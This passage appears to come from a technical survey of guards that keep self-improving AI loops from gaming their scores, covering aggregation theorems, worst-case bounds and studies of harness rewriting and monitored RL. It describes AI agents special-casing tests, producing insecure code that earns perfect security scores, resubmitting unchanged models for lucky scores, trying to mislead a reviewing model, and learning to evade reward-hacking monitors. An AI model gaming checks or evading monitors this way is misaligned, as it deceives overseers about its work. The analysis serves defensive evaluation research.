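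With one guarded score, the condition becomes J = wS + c. If w is positive, the score ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does. If w is zero, the true objective is the same for every policy, so no update can lower it. This nearly matches the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, but they also count a constant proxy as unhackable, since no update can raise it. If the score is constant, a guard that only forbids the score from falling would accept every update, including harmful ones.

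Like the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, this one holds for any set of policies that includes all small variations on one of its members. With a short list of fixed versions, a non-negative weighted sum is still enough for the scores to protect the goal, but it is no longer necessary, because the guard never has to rank the mixtures in between.

### The parallel with Harsanyi's theorem

Economists know another form of this result, the aggregation theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. In it, several people and a social observer each rank lotteries by average utility. If the observer is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone else is, then the observer's utility is a weighted sum of theirs plus a constant. De Meyer and Mongin derive Harsanyi's theorem from their own, and show that the weights can be non-negative exactly when the observer accepts every unanimous judgment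 that one lottery is at least as good as another.

The guarded scores correspond to the people, the true objective to the observer's utility, and the policies to the lotteries. But the theorem has a different use in each field. Harsanyi thought it reasonable to require that social judgments agree with unanimous preferences, and used that requirement to work out what form the judgments must take. A developer's true objective is already fixed, whether or not anyone can write it down. The developer has to find scores that cover everything in it, and adding more tests of a quality already measured does not cover one that was left out.

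An exact match is unlikely in practice, so it helps to know how much damage a near miss allows. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, answers this for utilities, and the result carries over to policies. Take any non-negative weights and subtract the weighted scores from the true objective. What remains is the part that the scores do not explain, and its spread is the difference between its highest and lowest values over all policies. The worst fall in J that the guard allows equals the smallest spread that any choice of weights can achieve:

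worst fall = minimum over w ≥ 0 of [max(J − Σ wᵢSᵢ) − min(J − Σ wᵢSᵢ)].

With only the two test scores guarded, the smallest spread in the coding example is 0.3, the fall from honest to insecure code. If security makes up a tenth of the true objective and hidden tests make up the rest, the worst fall shrinks to 0.06. This happens when the model switches from honest to insecure code on six sevenths of its tasks and special-cases the rest, which leaves the hidden score at exactly 0.7.

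This limit also covers a whole run, because if no accepted update lowers any score, the final scores are all at least as high as the starting ones. Allowing each score to fall below its starting value by a set tolerance permits a further loss. When the weighted sum is exact, that loss is at most the sum of each tolerance times its weight. For example, tolerances of 0.05 on hidden tests and security allow their average to fall by up to 0.05.

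### The worst case under fixed floors

Some designers set fixed floors instead of comparing each version with an earlier one. The worst system that could pass is then the solution to a linear program, a problem of minimising a weighted sum under linear constraints. The unknowns are the entries F(s, a) of the occupancy measure:

minimise Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a), subject to

- F(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action
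- Σₐ F(s, a) = I(s) + γ Σ T(s | s′, a′) · F(s′, a′) for every state s, where the second sum covers all s′ and a′
- Σ Rᵢ(s, a) · F(s, a) ≥ fᵢ for every guarded score i.

Here I(s) is the probability of starting in state s, and T(s | s′, a′) is the probability of reaching s after taking action a′ in state s′. The second constraint ensures that visits to a state match the starts there plus the arrivals from earlier states. The third contains the floors, where fᵢ is the minimum for score i.

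For the coding model, the only unknowns are the shares of tasks on which it uses each behaviour. The table gives the lowest value of the true objective that still passes as the designer adds floors.

| Floors | A worst mixture that passes | True objective |
|---|---|---|
| Visible 0.65 | all special-cased | 0.50 |
| Visible 0.65, hidden 0.65 | all insecure | 0.50 |
| Visible 0.65, hidden 0.65, security 0.85 | 83.3% honest, 9.5% special-cased, 7.1% insecure | 0.75 |

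An added floor can only remove policies from consideration, so the worst true value either rises or stays the same. In this example, the hidden-test floor leaves the worst case unchanged because the insecure style already passes it. The security floor raises the worst case from 0.50 to 0.75. The 0.75 also follows from the weighted sum, since a hidden score of at least 0.65 and a security score of at least 0.85 average at least 0.75.

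A limit that a developer derives from one exploit may not hold once a system combines two. When special-casing was the only exploit, the hidden-test floor limited it to 8.3% of tasks. If the model uses the insecure style on all its other tasks, it can special-case 21% and still score 0.65, because the insecure code's extra successes on hidden tests make up for the failures.

An added floor that improves the worst case can still lead to a worse outcome in some runs. It might reject a useful update early on, and the loop could then end with a weaker system. The program is also useful for reasoning, but a developer could not run it, since it requires the true objective and a description of everything the system might do. Its floors apply to true average scores, while a real guard uses noisy estimates of them.

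### The price of more scores

Because scores are noisy, each score added to an all-must-hold rule makes it reject more harmless updates. Suppose each check has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a harmless update, and the errors are independent. The rule then rejects 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% of harmless updates with five scores and 40% with ten. Even an update that clearly raises one of ten scores and leaves the others unchanged has a 37% chance of rejection.

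Those figures already assume some tolerance for noise. Under strict ratchets, an update with no effect might be equally likely to score slightly above or below each minimum, and would then pass five independent checks only 3% of the time. Scores that share tasks or a judge tend to have the same errors, so there are fewer false alarms, but each score also adds less new information.

A designer can restore the overall false alarm rate to 5% by making each check more lenient. With ten scores, each check may then wrongly fail only 0.5% of harmless updates. This makes the guard less sensitive. If an update lowers one score by 2.5 times its standard error, a check at the 5% level detects the loss 80% of the time, while a check at the 0.5% level detects it 47% of the time. More tasks per score would recover the lost sensitivity but require more evaluation.

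The weighted-sum condition suggests which scores are worth including despite the false alarms they add. In the coding example, the visible tests have a weight of zero once the guard uses hidden tests and security, so removing them would prevent some false alarms without reducing protection. The security score is worth keeping even if it is noisy. The two test scores can reproduce it only with negative weights, so a guard that lets both test scores rise cannot protect security.

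### Balancing gains against losses

The strict rule rejects an update that fixes many tasks but breaks a few, while a weighted sum may accept one that breaks many. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, propose a two-gate rule between these extremes for agents that rewrite their own harness. The rule separates the tasks the current agent fails from those it already solves, and allows some loss on the solved tasks if the gain on the failed ones is large enough to offset it.

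Let Z be the current agent's failure rate. A task that it fails in 30% of attempts counts 30% towards the failed group and 70% towards the retained group. The change in overall expected reward is then

change = L + (1 − Z) · C,

where L is Z times the average change on failed tasks, and C is the average change on retained tasks. If the average size of the changes on retained tasks, ignoring their direction, is at most δ, then C is at least −δ. The overall change is therefore at least L − (1 − Z)δ.

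The rule has one gate for each group. An update must reach a minimum value of L, and its average change on retained tasks must not exceed δ. Cai and colleagues set the minimum above (1 − Z)δ so the gain outweighs the largest loss the other gate permits. For an agent that fails 40% of its attempts, with δ = 0.05, L must exceed 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, which requires an average gain of more than 7.5 points on the failed tasks.

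The guard estimates L, Z and the retained-task change from validation tasks and subtracts a margin for the error in each. It accepts an update only if the remaining bound on the gain is positive. Under the paper's sampling conditions, the probability of accepting an update whose true gain is below that bound is at most a level the user can set. If these levels add up to at most 5% over a run, there is at least a 95% probability that the total improvement is at least the sum of the bounds for all accepted updates, even if later updates depend on earlier ones.

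This rule becomes too cautious as the agent improves, because it treats the whole allowance δ as a possible loss even when an update breaks nothing. With pass-or-fail tasks and δ = 0.05, an agent that fails fewer than about 4.8% of them can never pass both gates, because fixing every failure would gain less than the rule requires. Cai and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which subtracts the losses measured for each update, plus a margin for error. It can accept a small gain that comes with little loss, if the guard has enough data to measure both.

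Their own demonstration had little data. It used data-analysis coding problems from DS-1000. Of 96 changes that a model proposed independently, about 38% met the chosen targets in later tests on separate tasks, but the guard had approved only two. The targets were a value of at least 0.05 for L and an average change of at most 0.50 on retained tasks. By the formula above, meeting these targets guarantees an overall improvement only for an agent that fails more than 90% of its attempts. The experiment therefore shows how demanding the validation was but does not test the guarantee.

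The limit on retained tasks is also an average, so all of the loss can fall on a small group. With δ = 0.05, an update could ruin every task in a group making up 5% of retained tasks. The paper describes a stricter limit on the average of the largest changes, which protects every group above a chosen size, but for a group size of 5% it can require about 20 times as much data in the worst case.

Both gates use the same reward. An agent passes them if it special-cases the visible tests it used to fail and leaves its other answers alone, because its reward rises sharply on failed tasks and stays the same on retained ones. Cai and colleagues show that, as with a ratchet on one score, the guarantee applies to the true value only after subtracting twice the reward's largest possible error. If the hidden tests measure the true value, special-casing makes that error at least 0.9, so the amount subtracted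 is at least 1.8, which is more than any possible gain on a scale from 0 to 1.

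## How guards on several scores have performed

A second score adds little protection if it comes from the same tests as the first, as in Cai and colleagues' two gates. Suppose that each of two checks misses 20% of exploits. If their mistakes are independent, both checks miss only 4%. More generally, if each check misses a share m and their mistakes have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

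m² + ρ · m(1 − m).

At a correlation of 0.5, this is 12%. At a correlation of 1, it is 20%, so the second check adds nothing. The formula describes exploits that arise without regard to the checks, so the protection can shrink as a loop optimises against both checks.

### How often a second score disagrees

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) measured how often scores diverge during training on human preferences. The trained model was small, about the size of GPT-2, and a reward model provided the proxy score. Two outside judges, a Claude model and an OpenAI model, rated each response's helpfulness from 1 to 10. Abahana compared responses to the same prompt at neighbouring checkpoints and recorded whether each score had risen or fallen.

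The table shows the results for the most aggressive training setting, which had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. It leaves out the 136 of the 256 comparisons in which at least one of the two scores stayed the same.

| | Claude's rating rose | Claude's rating fell |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rose | 26 | 37 |
| Reward fell | 30 | 27 |

In 37 comparisons (14.5% of the total), the reward rose while the rating fell, which Abahana classifies as reward hacking. When both scores changed, they moved in the same direction only 44% of the time, so a guard on the reward would have given almost no information about the rating. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since the main analysis counted even tiny changes, and a judge's rating can shift by a point without a real difference in quality.

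The two judges' ratings moved in opposite directions in 9.4% of comparisons. A guard that allowed neither rating to fall would have rejected all of these changes, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which judge was right.

In three of the 12 training settings, the reward rose while the rating fell on some individual prompts, but the averages never showed this conflict. In one of these settings, it appeared in 12 of 128 comparisons.

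Abahana also tried to predict these cases from measurements taken before each change, such as the reward model's uncertainty and the judges' earlier disagreement. A simple statistical model predicted 79% of the cases, but five in six of its warnings were false. The same prompts could appear in both its training and test data, so it might do worse on new prompts.

### A perfect score on shared tasks

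Two scores can also agree and both be wrong. *Harmony Harness*, by Yu and colleagues, describes a loop that rewrites an agent's harness. The agent fills in missing code in real C and C++ projects. Unit tests check whether the code works, and an attack program checks whether it is secure. On the 30 tasks the loop used to choose between harnesses, the agent's code was both working and secure 46.7% of the time with the original harness.

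In one variant, the only condition for accepting an edit was that it did not lower the share of tasks that passed the functional tests. The model that wrote the edits could read the grader's raw error output from the same 30 tasks. The final harness scored 100% on functionality, on security and on both together, but Yu and colleagues inspected its code and found that it was not secure.

The agent had not altered the grader, because the system restored the scoring files before each evaluation and ran the agent in an isolated container. The acceptance rule did not include the security score, so this case did not test a guard on two scores. But a guard on both scores would also have accepted the final harness, because its security score was perfect. That score no longer worked as a check because the loop had optimised against feedback from the tasks that produced it. Yu and colleagues give no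 result for this variant on other tasks, so the size of the real loss is unknown.

Their full method treats security as a separate goal. It keeps several harnesses, each with its own pair of weights for functionality and security, and judges a harness by its largest weighted shortfall:

shortfall = the larger of λ₁(z₁ − f₁) and λ₂(z₂ − f₂),

where f₁ and f₂ are the two scores, z₁ and z₂ are the best values that any harness has reached so far, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights. A new harness replaces an old one if its shortfall is smaller. Suppose the best values are 0.80 for functionality and 0.90 for security, with equal weights. A harness that scores 0.80 and 0.60 has a shortfall of 0.15, and one that scores 0.68 and 0.70 has a shortfall of 0.10. The second harness wins, although the first has the higher total. This rule therefore puts pressure on the weaker score, but unlike an all-must-hold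 rule, it lets the stronger one fall.

At the end, the method picks the harness whose lower score is highest. It chooses using the same 30 tasks, so the new rule does not remove the problem of shared data. Yu and colleagues add other defences, including an editing step that looks for code fitted to the benchmark and either generalises it or moves it to a separate folder. They also set aside 60 tasks that neither the proposer nor the selection rule could use, half with familiar kinds of crash and half with unfamiliar ones.

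On the familiar held-out tasks, 86.7% of the code both worked and was secure, compared with 50.0% for the original harness. On the unfamiliar ones, it was 66.7%, against 36.7% for the original. The next table compares gains in security alone, in percentage points. The first two rows use Meta-Harness, another system for rewriting harnesses, and the third uses the Darwin Gödel Machine.

| Scores that guided the search | Security gain on the selection tasks | Security gain on unfamiliar tasks |
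|---|---|---|
| Functionality only | +3.3 | −3.4 |
| Security only | +13.3 | +3.3 |
| Both, combined into one reward | +20.0 | 0.0 |
| Both, kept separate in *Harmony Harness* | +36.6 | +20.0 |

The combined reward produced the second-largest gain on the selection tasks but no gain on unfamiliar ones. Some of its harnesses assumed that every task contained the same kind of memory error, which was often true of the selection tasks. The full method kept just over half of its gain on unfamiliar tasks. It also did well across benchmarks. A harness it developed on web application tasks produced working and secure code on 70.0% of the original 30 tasks, which were not used to develop it.

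These systems differ in more than how they combine scores, but one comparison held the rest of the method fixed. The shortfall rule reached 76.7% on the selection tasks, a weighted sum reached 70.0%, and a fixed minimum for security reached 60.0%. The first two differ by only two tasks out of 30. The result for the fixed minimum is easier to explain, because that rule does not reward further improvement in security once a harness has reached the minimum.

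### Cost limits and code review

A guard can also use evidence other than task results. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, tested a guard that considers how much computation an agent uses and what each edit contains. Their loop rewrites harnesses for Claude Opus 4.8. In one experiment, it selected edits on 120 legal tasks, with another language model grading the documents that the agent produced. Each candidate goes through four steps:

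1. A critic, which is also a language model, reads the edit and rejects it if it contains answers, names or other details specific to the selection tasks.
2. The candidate must pass a ratchet with a tolerance δ, measured from the best score so far. Xia and colleagues set δ by repeatedly scoring the unchanged harness, so it reflects the actual noise.
3. If the score has risen by more than δ over the current version, the candidate may use more tokens, up to a limit that grows with the gain. Otherwise, a weighted sum decides, with credit for saving tokens or for changing a kind of component that no accepted edit had changed before.
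4. Of the candidates that remain, the one with the highest score replaces the current version.

The guard rejects any edit that fails the score minimum, however much the edit cuts token use. In a coding experiment with the same rules, it rejected an edit that used 13.6% fewer tokens because the edit lowered the score by 2.81 points. The token limit is more flexible, allowing a 10% increase plus 25% for each additional successful test run. An edit with seven more successes could therefore use up to 185% more tokens, and the guard accepted that edit because it used only 130% more.

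Xia and colleagues also restrict what the loop can propose. They limit the number of changes in each candidate and give the proposer a record of earlier successes and failures. To measure the effects, they repeated the legal experiment without the acceptance rules, without the proposal rules, and without either. They then tested each final harness on 40 other legal tasks and on three benchmarks of professional work that the loop had never used.

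| Version | Selection tasks | Other legal tasks | Average of three other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| Neither set of rules | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| Proposal rules only | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| Acceptance rules only | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| Both sets of rules | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

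The four rewritten harnesses rank in exactly opposite orders on the selection tasks and on the three other benchmarks. A developer choosing by selection score would have picked the harness that improved least on the other benchmarks. The acceptance rules added 2.6 points on the other benchmarks and cut token use by about a third.

The four harnesses scored almost the same on the 40 held-out legal tasks. The loop had never used these tasks, but they came from the same benchmark as the selection tasks and were graded in the same style. The harness from Meta-Harness contained 730 words of instructions that restated how the legal benchmark awards marks. It scored 93.0 on the selection tasks and 89.2 on the held-out legal tasks, which equalled the full method's score, but only 40.6 on the other benchmarks.

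The improvement also appeared without an AI judge. After selection on one set of engineering design tasks, the score on a second set, graded by simulators, rose from 17.7 to 22.0 (the 95% confidence interval for the gain is 1.1 to 12.1 points). When Xia and colleagues repeated the full legal experiment, the average on the other benchmarks was 43.7, almost the same as before. They did not repeat the versions with fewer rules.

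The experiment removed the acceptance rules as a group, so it doesn't show which of them helped. The critic may have contributed little. It rejected only one of the 38 candidates it screened in the coding experiment, because the edit changed a component other than the stated one. The guard as a whole was strict, accepting four of the 32 candidates it scored in the legal experiment. Accepting fewer edits leaves fewer chances to adapt to the selection tasks, whatever the reason for each rejection.

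### Measuring drift from the first answer

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, combine a quality score with measures of how much a system has changed. They had the language model Qwen3-8B revise its answers to 189 coding, mathematics and truthfulness tasks for up to 20 rounds. The system stops revising an answer if the estimated risk of falling back from its best quality becomes too high, if the answer satisfies none of its explicit constraints, or if a drift index passes 0.44. The index is

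The combined score is a weighted sum of the changes in meaning (0.38), the distribution of responses (0.29), format (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12).

Each change ranges from 0 to 1, and the system measures it from the model's first answer, so small steps cannot add up unnoticed. But the index is a weighted sum, and a complete change in meaning adds only 0.38, which is below the limit if nothing else changes. The index also doesn't measure whether an answer got better or worse, so correcting a false answer can produce as much drift as replacing a true one.

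Average quality rose from 0.672 to 0.795 in coding, from 0.689 to 0.805 in mathematics and from 0.678 to 0.704 in truthfulness. Sahoo and colleagues found no constraint violations in coding or mathematics and 170 in truthfulness, 91 of which were fabrications. Average drift stayed between 0.32 and 0.36 in all three areas, so most of these fabrications probably raised no alarm.

The study provides little evidence that the alarms helped, because it includes no run without them. The feedback for each revision came from comparing the answer with the task's reference solution, so the gains may not carry over to new tasks. The paper gives conflicting figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of tasks on which revision settled before the limit. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that a system designed to evade the drift measure might succeed, and that the measure has limited value if the original model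 already behaves badly.

### Safety benchmarks with a capability veto

The most extensive separation of scores comes from Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. In it, AI agents searched for training methods that reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and reward hacking. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method could train the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

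The agents tried to improve three to five safety benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the system calculates the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

c = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 gives c = 0.5. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, (c₁ · c₂ · … · cₖ)^(1/k), and it is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0. This stops an agent from ignoring a benchmark, but the agent can still trade a loss on one benchmark for a gain on another. If two shares change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.4, the geometric mean rises from 0.5 to 0.6, even though performance on the second benchmark got worse.

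To protect general ability, the system disqualifies a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lies entirely below the original model's on a benchmark of general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following. No safety gain can compensate for this. However, a method can still pass if the benchmark has too few questions to confirm a loss. On a test of 500 questions where both models score about 50%, each interval extends about 4.4 points either way, so a model could lose eight points and still pass.

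The agents never saw examples from any of these benchmarks, and a further safety benchmark for each fault stayed hidden from them entirely. On that hidden benchmark, the method with the highest overall score beat the untrained model for all ten faults. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise only one benchmark, the result did not generalise. Several tests can cover more cases than one. For example, their suite of jailbreak benchmarks disguises harmful requests in three ways, so a method that learns to recognise one disguise gains little on the other two.

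Chen and colleagues next used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, which made it a validation set, so they needed new evidence for the final test. They used Petri, in which an AI model holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. These conversations last several turns, so they can reveal problems that single-question benchmarks miss. The chosen methods scored better than the untrained models for almost every fault and conversation length.

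Keeping a score out of the search also limits what an agent can gain by cheating. Monitoring identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. One such submission reached the top three on its leaderboard, but luck on the visible benchmarks would not carry over to the hidden one. In others, the agent imitated a benchmark's format in its training data or tried to mislead the model that reviewed its code. None of the 39 became a reported method.

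The search was cheap, at about $4 an hour per agent, or at most $960 for five agents over 48 hours, excluding training. The veto covers only three kinds of ability, so a method could damage others without being disqualified. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the safety gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### When a second score becomes a target

Chen and colleagues later asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The agent optimised the Petri score, which had been an independent test in the earlier work on small models. The system rejected methods that made any of the ten faults significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more likely to recognise that it was being tested. The best of more than 50 methods closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Since the loop selected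 this method by its Petri score, the 65% is weaker evidence than the Petri results for the small models.

Training directly on a second score creates more pressure than selection does. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on tasks with exploitable rewards and used a monitor to flag suspected reward hacking. The monitor was either a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, or a language model that reads the responses. The researchers compared subtracting reward from flagged responses with dropping those responses from training.

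Suppose a hack earns 3 points, an honest attempt earns 1 on average, and the monitor flags 70% of hacks. If each flagged hack loses 3 points, the average hack earns 0.9, less than an honest attempt. If training drops the flagged hacks instead, the other 30% still earn 3 points each and training reinforces them. But the penalty also trains the model to avoid whatever the monitor detects, which may be a sign of hacking and not the hacking itself.

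The results broadly fit this account. Dropping flagged responses stopped the model from learning to evade the probe by changing its internal activity. It did not end reward hacking, because the probe already missed some hacks. When the language model was the monitor, dropping responses did not help. Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking, but they also increased the incentive to satisfy the monitor without doing the task. In some runs with the strongest penalties, the model almost entirely stopped producing correct answers.

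In two other settings, Wong and colleagues got better results by making the monitors more sensitive and the training problems easier, using a more capable language model as the judge, and dropping responses flagged by the probe instead of penalising them. In a medical chat task, both types of monitor reduced reward hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a biography-writing task, the improved judge suppressed reward hacking, but the improved probe reduced it by only nine points. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method they tested fully prevented reward hacking without some loss of performance.

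A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to its usefulness. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that made mistakes at random, and found that one with 70% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors with equal or higher accuracy. A real monitor tends to miss the same kinds of hack each time, so the model can learn a pattern that random mistakes would not provide.

Different monitors can also share these blind spots. In three training runs against one language model judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. On the same responses, the accuracy of three other language models that were never used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Mahmoud and colleagues also kept their panel of judges out of training, but this result suggests that doing so may not be enough when the judges resemble the one that supplies the reward. For code, a developer could reduce the overlap in blind spots by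 running the program on new inputs, since the outcome would not depend on how convincing the response looks to a language model.
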